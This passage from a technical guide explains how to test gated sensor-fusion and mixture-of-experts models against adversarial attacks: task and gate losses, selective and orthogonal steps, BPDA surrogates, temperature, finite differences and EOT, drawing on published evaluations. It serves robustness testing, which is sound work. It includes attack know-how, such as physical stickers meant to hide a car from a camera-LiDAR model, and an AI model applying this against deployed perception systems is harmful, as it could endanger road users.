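For any defense that is differentiable from end to end, Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the task loss alone and adding other terms only if that attack fails. This objective has no weight to tune, and improving it moves the model directly toward a wrong answer. It may be enough for a soft gate that isn't saturated. With a hard gate, the gradient lacks the part that changes the selection, so the attack can stall even though the objective is correct.

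*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares three attacks on image classifiers with four branches and a top-1 gate. The whole-model attack chooses a perturbation δ to maximise the loss of Σ wᵢ(x+δ) eᵢ(x+δ), where wᵢ are the gate weights and eᵢ are the branch outputs. The branch-only attack holds the weights at their clean values and uses Σ wᵢ(x) eᵢ(x+δ), and the gate-only attack holds the branch outputs at their clean values and uses Σ wᵢ(x+δ) eᵢ(x). The reported accuracy is always that of the complete model, including its gate, on the perturbed images. The attack budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on TinyImageNet, which has somewhat larger images.

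| Model and attack method | Clean accuracy | Whole-model attack | Branch-only attack | Gate-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, PGD | 92.14% | 52.54% | 3.11% | 54.67% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, AutoAttack | 92.14% | 14.25% | 2.95% | 55.2% |
| TinyImageNet, ordinary training, AutoAttack | 82.05% | 14.24% | 26.11% | 58.95% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, PGD | 79.08% | 53.74% | 73.85% | 78.91% |

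Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the branches are more vulnerable than the gate because they are more complex networks. The gap between 52.54% and 3.11% matters more to a tester. Both attacks searched the same set of perturbations and attacked the same complete model, so a perfect whole-model attack would have left accuracy at 3.11% or lower. PGD on the task loss therefore overstated this model's robust accuracy by at least 49 points. A likely reason, which the experiment did not isolate, is that the gate switched branches during the attack, forcing PGD to start again on a new one each time. Holding the weights fixed prevents this switching.

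The whole-model attack is the strongest in the last two rows of the table, by 20 points for the adversarially trained model. So neither objective can replace the other, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues take the lowest of the three figures as the model's robustness. In all these models, the gate and every branch receive the same image, so the experiment shows how much the choice of objective can change measured robustness, but it doesn't test a gate that must choose between a clean and a corrupted sensor.

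### Adding a gate loss

If the task loss stalls, the obvious repair is to add a term for the gate:

maximise L_task(x+δ) + λ · L_gate(x+δ)

The weight λ sets how much the gate term counts. Adding this term takes a few lines of code, and it helps with a hard gate because a loss on the scores sᵢ has a usable gradient even where the weights have none. If the gate has excluded the camera branch, the task loss has zero gradient with respect to the camera image. The total gradient is then λ∇L_gate, so any positive λ gives the same sign step. PGD moves toward admitting the camera, and the task term starts to contribute only once the camera is admitted.

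From that point λ matters a lot, because both terms share one perturbation budget. A pixel that has moved by the full ε to satisfy the gate condition can't move any further in the same direction to mislead the camera branch. Bryniarski and colleagues use the term *perturbation waste* for an attack that uses more budget than it needs on one condition while the other is still unmet. They write the conditions as c₁(x′) ≤ 0 and c₂(x′) ≤ 0, and an input shows waste if c₁(x′) < −α < 0 for some positive α but c₂(x′) > 0. In a gated model, the camera branch might lead the gate scores by 5 points, when any lead would be enough, while the fused answer is still correct.

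Tuning λ may not avoid this, because the right λ can change during a single attack. Tramèr and colleagues note that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is often 10⁻⁵ or smaller when a classifier is confident, and can be as large as 1 when its top two classes are almost tied. Take a pixel whose gate gradient is −0.01 throughout. Early on, with a task gradient of 0.00001, the task term decides the pixel's direction only if λ is below 0.001. Later, with a task gradient of 1, the gate term decides it only if λ is above 100. No single value meets both conditions. Bryniarski and colleagues make the same point more generally. Because the loss is not convex, λ has to suit both the start and the end of the search, and in the worst case no constant value does.

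The sign step in PGD doesn't solve this, because it rescales the sum only after the larger term already dominates it. Using the logit margin as the task loss helps more. This loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right one, and Tramèr and colleagues found that its gradient usually varies by no more than a factor of ten. Using margins for both the gate and the task puts the two terms on a similar scale. A tester can then run the attack for several values of λ, say from 0.01 to 100 in factors of ten, and keep the worst result for each input. This covers the range of scales, but it doesn't help when λ needs to change during an attack.

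Adding more loss terms to the sum makes the objective worse. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined an image detector whose designers had attacked it with four loss terms, only one of which had a weight, and suspected that the classifier term would dominate the others. They also found that the designers' attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with a cross-entropy loss and over 32% with a margin loss, and traced the difference to code that had left out PGD's sign step. They replaced the summed loss with an attack that made a high-confidence adversarial image and moved it back toward the original until it passed the detector's checks.

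*Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* is the best published test of the weighted sum on a gated model. It attacked an adversarially trained model with four branches, which reached about 50% accuracy on clean clips from UCF-101, a set of short videos of human actions. The router loss in its joint attack is the cross-entropy between the router's output on the attacked clip and the branch the router chose for the clean clip, so maximising this loss drives the router away from its original choice. Both the task loss and the router loss also include a sensitivity term, the squared change in output divided by the squared change in input. The attack adapts its step size frame by frame.

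Because of these extras, plain PGD is the wrong baseline for measuring the effect of the router loss. At ε = 14/255, PGD on the task loss left 14.84% robust accuracy. Adding the sensitivity term and the frame-wise steps, still without a router loss, lowered it to 11.10%. The same kind of attack on the router alone left 21.65%, and the joint attack left 4.73%. The effect of adding the router loss is therefore the drop from 11.10% to 4.73%. Comparing the joint attack with PGD would also attribute to the router loss almost four points that came from the extras.

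A steered version of the joint attack, which also pushed the router toward the branch it had ranked lowest on the clean clip, left 2.54%. The extra gain from steering is less certain, because a second set of results in the same study, for a model of the same kind, gives 5.17% for the steered attack, and the difference between the two results is larger than that gain. Including a router loss helped in both sets. Without one, the attack left 15.82% in the second set, and the steered joint attack gained between eight and eleven points in each set. In this model too, a single stream feeds the router and all the branches.

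### Objectives that rise without a stronger attack

An objective is *consistent* if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations use inconsistent objectives, and that better gradients don't solve the problem, because even a perfect optimiser can maximise such an objective without fooling the model.

The weighted sum is inconsistent in this way. In a two-class problem with λ = 1, suppose one perturbation gives L_task = 0.2 and L_gate = 3, so the model still assigns the right class a probability of 82%. Another gives L_task = 2.5 and L_gate = 0, which lowers that probability to 8%. Only the second causes a misclassification, but the first scores 3.2 and the second 2.5, so the search selects the first. Capping the gate term at κ = 0.5 lowers the first score to 0.7, and the search then selects the second. The cap limits how much the attack can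 gain from the gate alone, but it doesn't make the sum consistent in every case.

Tramèr and colleagues describe a similar error in an evaluation of an image classifier that had one detector network per class and predicted the class whose detector scored highest. The designers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. It could do this by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class and maximised its detector's lead over the others. Once that lead was large enough, they raised the target's score further so that the model would not reject the input. They repeated this for each wrong class. With the rejection threshold set to refuse 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

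A router loss that only pushes the gate away from its clean choice can have the same defect in a fusion model. If the gate relies on the camera for a clean input and the attacker corrupts the camera, the loss rises as the gate drops the camera, which is what the defender wants. The video study avoided this problem because every branch received the attacked clip, but an attack on a single source needs to specify a target branch.

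An attack on a gate should also keep a fixed target instead of switching to the currently weakest branch at every step. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a speech-recognition defense that transcribes the opening part of a recording separately and checks that it matches the start of the full transcription. If the attack had pulled the partial transcription toward the current full one, the two losses would have worked against each other, because the full transcription was also changing. They pulled both toward one phrase chosen in advance and succeeded on every recording. The median change was 46 units on a 16-bit scale, compared with 41 for an undefended model.

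An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. One image defense took a majority vote among three models, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three probability outputs, even though they knew that fooling two models would be enough. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, whereas the original evaluation had reported 13.5% at the larger ε = 0.1. Such a success is sound evidence if the tester confirms each adversarial input on the real model, but a failed attack with an inconsistent loss is poor evidence of robustness.

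### Selective and orthogonal steps

Selective steps remove λ altogether. At each step the attack works on one condition only, whichever is still unmet. Bryniarski and colleagues write this for a detector and an attack with a chosen target class t: while f(x′) ≠ t, the step follows the classifier's loss, and once f(x′) = t it follows the detector's score. For a gate with target branch k, the same idea gives the step direction

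d = ∇L_gate if mₖ(x′) < κ, and d = ∇L_task otherwise

The order is reversed because a hard gate that excludes the attacked stream leaves the task loss with no gradient with respect to that stream. Since each step uses only one gradient, the relative size of the two no longer matters, and no step works on a condition that the attack has already met. The selective loss in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) switches each term off once its own condition holds, but it adds the two terms while neither condition holds, so their relative size matters again at the start of the attack.

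Selective steps can still fail to make progress, because the gradients of the two losses often point in nearly opposite directions and each step then undoes the one before. This is likely when a fusion gate works well. Such a gate has learned to lower the weight of a stream whose content looks wrong, so changes that mislead the camera branch often lower the camera's score too.

Orthogonal steps deal with this conflict by removing from one gradient the part that would disturb the other loss. When the attack works on the task, it moves along

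d = ∇L_task − (⟨∇L_task, ∇L_gate⟩ / ‖∇L_gate‖²) ∇L_gate

This direction is perpendicular to ∇L_gate, so a small enough step leaves the gate loss nearly unchanged. When the attack works on the gate, the two gradients swap roles. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the subtraction leaves zero and the attack must use selective steps instead.

Two details can spoil an implementation. The first is the projection formula. Bryniarski and colleagues describe the result as orthogonal to the other loss's gradient, but their printed formula, on the usual reading of its subscripts, projects the wrong way and only rescales the original gradient. Lapid and colleagues print the same form. The second is PGD's sign function, which can break the orthogonality. If the gate gradient over two pixels is (1, 3) and the orthogonal step is (3, −1), their inner product is zero. Taking signs turns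 the step into (1, −1), whose inner product with the gate gradient is −2, so the gate loss falls. Bryniarski and colleagues write their update without a sign. A tester who needs the sign step for an ℓ∞ budget should check that the gate loss stays level.

Bryniarski and colleagues tried these steps on four published image detectors, three on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, a large photo benchmark. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and the detector, and each attack had to make the classifier output one randomly chosen wrong class and get past the detector. The *honeypot* defense plants decoy patterns in training and flags inputs that resemble them. *Dense-layer analysis* trains a second network on the classifier's hidden activations. The *sensitivity inconsistency* detector compares the classifier with a twin that sees a transformed image, and the *steganalysis* detector uses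 statistics of neighbouring pixels. The table gives attack success at ε = 0.01 with each detector set to flag 5% of clean images.

| Detector | Success in the earlier evaluation | Selective steps | Orthogonal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

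At the more usual budget of 0.031, every attack Bryniarski and colleagues ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. They report 0% accuracy for all four protected classifiers with a detection AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. That overstates the result for steganalysis, where they put the AUC at almost exactly 0.5. They had also replaced that detector's original final classifier with a small neural network that they could differentiate. Neither selective nor orthogonal steps were better throughout. Selective steps did far better against dense-layer analysis, but when the honeypot detector was allowed to flag half of all clean images, orthogonal steps still succeeded 93% of the time and selective steps 50.5%. It makes sense to run both and keep the worse result for the defense on each input. Bryniarski and colleagues discourage others from applying their method blindly to new defenses.

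Lapid and colleagues later tested both kinds of step on image detectors at ε = 16/255. Before retraining, their six detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against PGD aimed at the classifier alone. Against selective and orthogonal steps, the AUC was almost always at or near zero. They then retrained the detectors on adversarial images made with orthogonal steps, and attack success at a 5% false-positive rate fell to between 0% and 6%.

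The retrained detectors may be better, but their success rates were measured against the same two attacks, one of which supplied the training images. The attacks may also be weaker than they could be, because detection improved as ε grew. A larger ε still allows every smaller perturbation, so it can't make an optimal attacker weaker.

### Trying every gate setting

A hard gate at the fusion stage has few possible selections, so the tester can try each one. Let Fₖ be the model with its gate held at setting k. For each k, the attack maximises mₖ until it reaches κ, then maximises L(Fₖ(x′), y), returning to mₖ whenever it drops below κ. The tester then runs the real model, with its gate free, on each result and counts the input as robust only if the attack fails for every k.

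This is the multi-targeted attack from image classification, with branches in place of classes. Tramèr and colleagues used it against a classifier that passed each prediction to a detector for the predicted class. The designers' own adaptive attack first fooled the classifier, then tried to raise the scores of all the wrong-class detectors at once, although only the predicted class's detector could reject the input. Attacking one target class at a time, with 100 PGD steps each, cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11% when the detector flagged 5% of clean images. Against another image defense, which combined several networks through an error-correcting code, a basic attack cut accuracy to just under 20%. Trying every target class, with five random starts for each and stopping at any step that fooled the model, cut it to below 5%.

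Enumeration suits a fusion gate because it needs no λ and keeps the target fixed, so the search doesn't waste steps moving between branches. Once the gate selects the target, the attack is ordinary PGD on a differentiable network. The results also show where the model is weak. If the attack reaches the camera branch on most inputs but seldom makes it wrong, the robustness comes from the branch, not the gate. If the attack can't raise the camera's score above the others on a given input, that is some evidence that the gate holds there, but how strong it is depends on how thorough the search was.

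The test needs one full attack per gate setting. A top-1 gate over n branches has n settings, a top-2 gate has n(n−1)/2, and a hard version of the leave-one-out gate for n streams has n+1. Some settings need less work. If the chosen branch doesn't use the attacked stream, and the stream has no other route to the output, the attack only has to switch the gate to that branch, and it then succeeds exactly when that branch is wrong on its own. The attack on the distant pedestrian works this way, and for a two-branch model it adds one run that takes little compute.

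As with any set of attacks, the worst case has to be taken separately for each input. Zhang, Xu and colleagues use the lowest of three accuracies, each measured over the whole test set, and this figure can be too high. Recording whether each input passes or fails under each setting gives the right figure without running more attacks.

Soft gates have no separate settings to enumerate. A tester can still target each branch in turn by maximising log wₖ up to a cap, but the task loss already has a gradient through the weights, so this mainly checks for saturation. Gates that choose separately for every cell of a map have too many settings to enumerate, since two branches and a map of 100 by 100 cells give 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations. In practice, a tester can instead pick the cells around one object, such as the car the attacker wants to hide, and treat them as a single gate with a single target branch.

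## Getting a usable gradient through a hard gate

When a gate has too many settings to try one by one, or the tester wants to use the task loss to find which change of selection would do the most harm, the attack needs a gradient that passes through the selection. The true gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker has to replace it. The usual replacement is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in their study of obfuscated gradients. BPDA runs the real model in the forward pass and replaces the hard step with a smooth approximation only in the backward pass.

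### A hard choice forward, a smooth one backward

For a top-k gate, one step of the attack goes as follows.

1. Run every branch on the current input, including those the gate is about to drop, and compute the scores sᵢ.
2. Apply the real selection. This gives the real weights hᵢ, which are zero outside the top k, and the real output F = Σᵢ hᵢeᵢ.
3. Go backward from the loss to F in the ordinary way to get g, the gradient of the loss with respect to F. The gradient with respect to the weight of branch i is then ⟨g, eᵢ⟩.
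4. At the selection, replace the true derivative with that of a softmax, pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T). The constant T is the *temperature*.
5. Continue backward through the network that computes the scores, add the content term and take a normal PGD step.

The resulting gate term is

(1/T) Σⱼ pⱼ ⟨g, eⱼ − F_p⟩ ∇sⱼ, with F_p = Σᵢ pᵢeᵢ

It has the same form as the gate term of a soft gate, but g comes from the output of the real model.

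For a threshold gate, the tester keeps the hard decision in the forward pass, with h = 1 if the score s exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, and uses the derivative of a sigmoid in the backward pass. The sigmoid is p = 1/(1 + exp(−(s − τ)/T)), where T is the temperature, and its derivative with respect to s is p(1 − p)/T. If the model renormalizes the surviving weights, the tester replaces only the derivative of the 0-or-1 decision and lets the software differentiate the rest.

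In an automatic-differentiation library the substitution takes one line, known as the *straight-through* formula:

ŵᵢ = pᵢ + sg(hᵢ − pᵢ)

The stop-gradient operator sg returns its argument unchanged but has a derivative of zero. The two copies of pᵢ cancel in the forward pass, leaving hᵢ, and only the derivative of pᵢ remains in the backward pass. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to train a router that picks one add-on module for each word fragment a language model processes.

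An attacker who copies training code should check which branches contribute to the gradient. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report on a trillion-parameter language model, uses a straight-through formula for top-k routing, but its gradient sums contributions from the selected experts only, so the gradient for an unselected expert's score contains no information about that expert's output. Skipping unselected experts makes sense in a model with many experts, but a fusion model has only a handful of branches, so the attacker can run them all.

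The stand-in belongs only in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using it in both passes made one of their attacks useless and another many times weaker. Suppose a gated model's LiDAR branch favors "truck" by 3 points, its corrupted camera branch favors "empty road" by 10, and the real gate excludes the camera. A softened gate that gave the camera 30% of the weight would favor "empty road" by 0.9, so an attack on the softened model would stop there and report success, even though the real model would still favor "truck" by 3.

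The stand-in doesn't have to resemble the hard step closely. Athalye and colleagues broke thermometer encoding by replacing each of its 0-or-1 threshold steps with a ramp that rises from zero at the threshold. (Their paper defines the encoding as the ramp rounded down, but only rounding up reproduces it.) On a model without adversarial training, the designers' own attack reduced accuracy to 50% at ε = 0.031. BPDA with the ramp reduced it to 1% at half that ε and to 0% at the same ε.

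That ramp would be a poor choice for a gate because its slope is zero below the threshold, where the score of a dropped stream lies. A pixel compared with many thresholds is usually above some of them, but a gate often has only one. The sigmoid has a nonzero slope on both sides of the threshold.

Even a good surrogate can push the attack in the wrong direction. The factor ⟨g, e_camera − F_p⟩ measures whether giving the camera more weight would raise the loss, with the camera branch as it stands. If the gate has excluded the camera and the camera branch is still confidently right, more weight would lower the loss, so the attack pushes the camera's score further down. The camera's content term is also zero, because its real weight is zero. An attack that uses only the task loss can therefore stall, so the tester should also run the surrogate with a loss that targets a particular branch.

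### Choosing the temperature

With two branches, the surrogate's gate term is p(1 − p)/T times a vector that doesn't depend on T. The table lists p(1 − p)/T for three gaps between the branch scores.

| Gap between scores | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.00045 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.018 | 0.024 |

At T = 0.1, the gate term is much larger than the content term near the boundary and close to zero elsewhere, so the surrogate behaves almost like the hard step. At T = 10, the gate term is small everywhere and hardly changes with distance to the boundary. For a given gap, the gate term is largest when T is about 0.65 times the gap. A sensible starting value is therefore two-thirds of the typical gap on the test set. The attack can then be repeated at several values of T, keeping the worst result for each input.

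The temperature T matters less if a top-1 gate over two branches has excluded the attacked stream, because PGD's sign step then only needs the gate's term in the gradient to be nonzero.

With three or more branches, a high temperature also changes the direction of the surrogate gradient. Suppose a top-1 gate over LiDAR, camera and radar has scores of 3, 2.9 and −5, and switching from LiDAR would raise the loss by about 1 for the camera and 2 for the radar. An attacker can easily switch the gate to the camera but probably not to the radar. At T = 1, the surrogate gradient pushes the camera's score up roughly 900 times as strongly as the radar's. At T = 100, the three softmax weights are nearly equal, and the gradient pushes the radar's score up 36 times as strongly as the camera's. The attack then uses its budget on a switch it probably can't achieve.

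Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, describe a training method that gradually lowers the temperature from a high value. An attack could use the same schedule, so that early steps respond to distant branches and later steps to the nearest boundary. One reason for caution is that the models they trained with estimated gradients, including gradients from this method, often did worse than models with hand-designed routing. However, an attacker's task is easier than training, because the model is fixed and the attacker can run every candidate input through the real gate.

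Surrogates can also cause gradient masking. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) studies spiking networks, which train with surrogate gradients because their units fire when they cross a threshold. One undefended design, SEW-ResNet, appeared about as resistant to attack as some of the best published defenses, while another, Spiking-ResNet, did not. The proposed explanation is that sparse input gradients hinder the attack's search. If so, part of that resistance may be a failure of the attack. A map gate with a low temperature could produce the same effect, because most cells would lie far from their boundaries and contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

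### Why noise smooths a threshold

Noise offers another way to give a hard gate a slope. Suppose the gate computes an anomaly score q for the camera and keeps the camera when q is at most τ. Add Gaussian noise η with mean zero and standard deviation σ to the score. The gate now keeps the camera when η ≤ τ − q, which happens with probability

Φ((τ − q)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability is also the expected weight, and it is smooth in q. Its slope is −φ((τ − q)/σ)/σ, where φ is the bell curve itself. If the score is 1 above the threshold, noise with σ = 1 gives a slope of −0.24. With σ = 0.1 the slope is about −8 × 10⁻²², so too little noise fails in the same way as too low a temperature.

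The resemblance is exact for logistic and Gumbel noise. Adding logistic noise of scale T to a score makes the expected weight of a threshold gate a sigmoid with temperature T. Adding independent Gumbel noise of scale T to every score makes the expected weights of a top-1 gate a softmax with temperature T. For these gates, the straight-through formula therefore uses the slope of the expected weight under noise, without sampling any noise.

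An attacker who averages backpropagated gradients over noisy copies of the input gets no gate term, because in every draw the gate's weight is 0 or 1 and its derivative is zero. The average weight does have a slope, but averaging these gradients doesn't recover it. The averaged gradient still includes each branch's content term, in proportion to how often the noise selects that branch, so it helps the attacker corrupt the camera branch but doesn't push the gate toward selecting it.

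To include the jumps, the attacker has to compare loss values. For Gaussian noise δ of width σ on the input, the gradient of the average loss is

E[(L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)) δ] / (2σ²)

This *finite-difference* estimate needs only the model's outputs, and a draw in which the gate flips counts for as much as the loss changes.

For a single fusion gate, however, input noise may never produce such a flip. Noise of width ε shifts the gate margin m by about ε‖∇m‖₂, while an attack that moves every input value by ε in the most damaging direction shifts it by ε‖∇m‖₁. If the gradient is equally large for all d input values, the attack moves the margin √d times as far. That factor is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 2,000 for a colour image of 1600 by 900 pixels. If an attack could flip a gate on a CIFAR-10 image with a fifth of its budget, noise would have to shift the margin by 11 standard deviations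 to do the same. Input noise suits networks with a jump close to every input, but for one gate at the fusion stage it is better to add the noise to the score, which again means using a surrogate.

With a top-1 gate and few branches, the attacker can also avoid the linear approximation ⟨g, eⱼ − F_p⟩, which is unreliable when a confident model makes g tiny. If Lᵢ is the loss when branch i is the sole output, the expected loss under Gumbel noise is L̄ = Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ, and the gate term of its gradient is (1/T) Σᵢ pᵢ(Lᵢ − L̄)∇sᵢ. With two or three branches, the attacker can compute every term of this sum. REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that Muqeeth and colleagues also tested, instead estimates the sum by sampling one expert at a time, and its estimates vary widely.

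### Physical attacks over many viewing conditions

A sticker on a car has to work at many distances and angles and in different light, so the attacker optimises its average effect over simulated views. This method is called *expectation over transformation*, or EOT. The gate's anomaly score varies between views, which has the same effect as the noise above. If the scores are roughly normal with mean q̄ and standard deviation σ, the gate keeps the camera in a share Φ((τ − q̄)/σ) of the views. A slightly better sticker gets past the gate in slightly more views, so the average loss changes smoothly even though the gate is hard.

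Expectation over transformation (EOT) does not by itself give the attacker a usable gradient through a hard gate. EOT usually averages backpropagated gradients, which assumes that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. That assumption fails where the gate jumps, and the gate's contribution to the gradient is missing from every simulated view. The attacker has to use a surrogate gate inside each view or take finite differences over views. Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) against two image transformations that were both random and non-differentiable. They reduced an ImageNet classifier to 0% accuracy and made it output the class they chose every time. Those defenses cleaned up the input of an image classifier, so the result supports the method but gives no success rate for gated fusion.

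The attacker can also use the spread of scores to decide how far past the gate to push. For the gate to keep the camera in 95% of views, the mean score must be 1.64σ below the threshold. If the mean score is just below the threshold, the perturbation passes the gate in only about half of views. The safety margin κ in a gate loss should therefore grow with the spread.

The attack should use new views at each step. Athalye and colleagues examined a defense that randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had tested it against an attack that used a fixed set of random patterns, and the model kept 32.8% accuracy. Drawing new random patterns at every step reduced accuracy to 0.0%. A physical attack built on ten fixed camera angles could overfit to those angles in the same way and make a fusion model look safer than it is.

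### Attacks that need no gradient from the model

BPDA requires access to the gate's scores and some judgment about the stand-in. Finite differences require neither, but the number of random directions they need grows with d, the number of input values being perturbed. For a loss that is nearly linear over the width of the noise, an estimate from n random directions has a cosine similarity of about √(n/(n + d)) with the true gradient. With 10,000 random directions, each tried in both signs, the similarity is 0.87 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.05 for a 1600 by 900 colour image. A tester can reduce d by perturbing a coarse grid or a small patch, but this limits the attacker, so a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness.

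Finite differences are one form of *score-based* attack, which uses the model's output probabilities to guide the search. *Decision-based* attacks use only the final answer. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) explain in *Beware the Black-Box* that decision-based attacks find the boundary between classes by binary search, and that both kinds of attack can work where gradient masking has defeated a white-box attack. They also warn that a form of masking can make score-based attacks fail, for example when the output stays flat around the input, and that decision-based attacks may do badly on randomized models.

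A decision-based attack on a fusion model could start from a camera image of another scene that makes the gate select the camera and the model answer wrongly. It would then move the image toward the clean one, rejecting any step that made the answer right again. Because the starting image already makes the gate select the camera, the attack doesn't have to find a way to switch it. Tramèr and colleagues state that decision-based attacks can perform as well as gradient-based ones if run until they converge.

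A *transfer* attack creates a perturbation on one model and tries it on another. For a hard-gated target, the obvious source model is a copy with the same weights and a softmax in place of the hard selection. Tramèr and colleagues say transfer can be strong when the copy is nearly identical to the target, and they regard BPDA as an instance of this approach. As already described, a perturbation may fool the soft-gated copy by producing mixtures the real gate never forms, but these perturbations make good starting points for other attacks.

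Copies trained from scratch are much less useful, because two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally. Tramèr and colleagues report that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such attacks therefore can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

| Method | Model runs per step | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gradient (BPDA) | One forward and one backward, with all branches | First choice for a gate at the fusion stage |
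| Backpropagated gradients averaged over random draws | Ten or more forward and backward | The model or the view is random; add a surrogate for any hard gate |
| Finite differences, score-based search | Hundreds to thousands forward | Selection inside many layers, small inputs, or doubts about the surrogate |
| Decision-based search | A few to hundreds forward | Flat or unavailable output probabilities |
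| Transfer from a soft-gated copy | One forward and one backward on the copy | A quick first test, or starting points for other attacks |

### The k-winners-take-all defense and its defeat

The k-winners-take-all activation of Xiao and colleagues is the best-documented case of a hard selection that defeated gradient attacks until a better gradient attack succeeded. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer of an ordinary image classifier, and the strongest version keeps 10%.

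Xiao and colleagues knew about BPDA but expected it to fail. They knew of no smooth approximation of such a network. Even if one existed for a single layer, they argued, the attacker would have to apply it at every layer, and the errors would build up too quickly for any attack based on an estimated gradient to succeed.

Xiao and colleagues tested the defense on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. Their attacks included 40-step PGD, a 20-step momentum variant, C&W and DeepFool. They also ran transfer attacks, including one that used an independently trained copy of the defended network. The transfer attacks did less damage than the white-box ones, which they took as a sign that their network didn't have the weakness Athalye and colleagues had found in earlier defenses.

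Tramèr and colleagues found several gaps in that evaluation. It included no score-based or decision-based attacks, and they considered transfer attacks a poor substitute. The attacks used few steps and were not repeated, although repeating an attack can lower accuracy by ten points or more. C&W and DeepFool minimize the total squared size of the change, but the evaluation scored them on the largest change to any pixel. Accuracy under those two should have been much higher than under attacks designed for that limit, but it was often close.

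They first ran standard PGD for 400 steps on the released models. The loss fluctuated wildly without rising reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images by chance. Because the network's scores had plateaus and sudden flips, they concluded that an attack should estimate the gradient over a wider region.

Their final attack ran for 100 steps at ε = 8/255. At each step it drew 20,000 random perturbations, in pairs of opposite sign, from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, and combined the results into one gradient estimate, for a total of two million evaluations per image.

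| Model | Clean accuracy | Claimed robust accuracy | Under the 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Standard activation, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Standard activation, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | not tested |

The clean accuracies and the figures for the standard activation come from Xiao and colleagues. Their table gives 50.7% for one figure that Tramèr and colleagues quote as 50.0%.

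Tramèr and colleagues describe a black-box attack that queries the model and estimates gradients from finite differences, but their printed formula averages backpropagated gradients at the noisy points. The formula also divides by the noise width, which makes sense for finite differences but has no purpose in a plain average, so it is probably a misprint. This matters to anyone adapting the attack to a hard fusion gate, because the printed version would leave out the gate term.

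The attack used finite differences, so it did not need the smooth approximation that Xiao and colleagues thought impossible. Finite differences treat the network as a single function, so error does not build up layer by layer. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether ordinary gradient descent could succeed with some smooth version of the activation. Xiao and colleagues may be right that no such version exists, but that would rule out only one kind of attack.

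### What a weak attack does to adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to answer correctly on the attacked inputs. If the attack can't find the inputs that would fool the model, the model never learns to resist them. The k-winners-take-all network was trained against PGD with 8 steps and ended with 0.16% robust accuracy. The same architecture with a standard activation, trained the same way, kept 43.6% under the attacks of Xiao and colleagues. The stronger attack might lower the 43.6% somewhat but is unlikely to bring it to zero, since PGD works as intended on a network with a standard activation.

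Thermometer encoding shows the same pattern with a smaller drop in accuracy. Its designers trained the model against their own discrete attack and claimed 80% accuracy, which BPDA cut to 30%. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for a model with ordinary adversarial training and no encoding, so the defense made the model weaker than ordinary adversarial training alone.

The same harm is likely in a fusion model with a hard gate. PGD on the camera input gets a zero gradient whenever the gate selects the LiDAR branch, so adversarial training on those inputs uses clean images or random noise in place of real attacks. The model therefore isn't trained to stop a manipulated camera image from switching the gate to the camera branch. Training may even lower the loss by making the gate harder to differentiate through, without making the model more robust.

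*Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* provides similar evidence. Its video model's router remained vulnerable to attack after standard adversarial training, but a hidden gate gradient may not be the cause.

The obvious remedy is to give the training attack a surrogate gradient and a loss that covers the gate. Finite differences take too much compute here, because 8 steps with 20,000 draws each would need 160,000 model evaluations per image in every pass through the data. A surrogate takes little more compute than ordinary PGD if the model has few branches. The tester should still use a different, stronger attack for the final evaluation, since the model may have learned to resist the surrogate it trained on.

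### Checking the surrogate

An attack through a surrogate counts as a success only if the real model, with its hard gate, gives a wrong answer. The straight-through formula makes this easy to check because its forward pass is the real model. The tester should keep the worst input found at any step, save it in the sensor's number format and run the model on it again. Rounding to 8 bits can change each pixel by half an intensity level, which is a sixteenth of a budget of 8/255 and may be enough to reverse a gate switch that had only a small margin.

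The direction needs a check of its own. Comparing the whole surrogate gradient with a finite-difference estimate won't work for large images, where even a perfect surrogate would show a similarity near 0.05. Random test directions are no better, since they almost never flip the gate. A more useful test moves the input along u = sign(∇mₖ), the direction that raises target branch k's margin fastest, and measures

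[L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)] / (2h)

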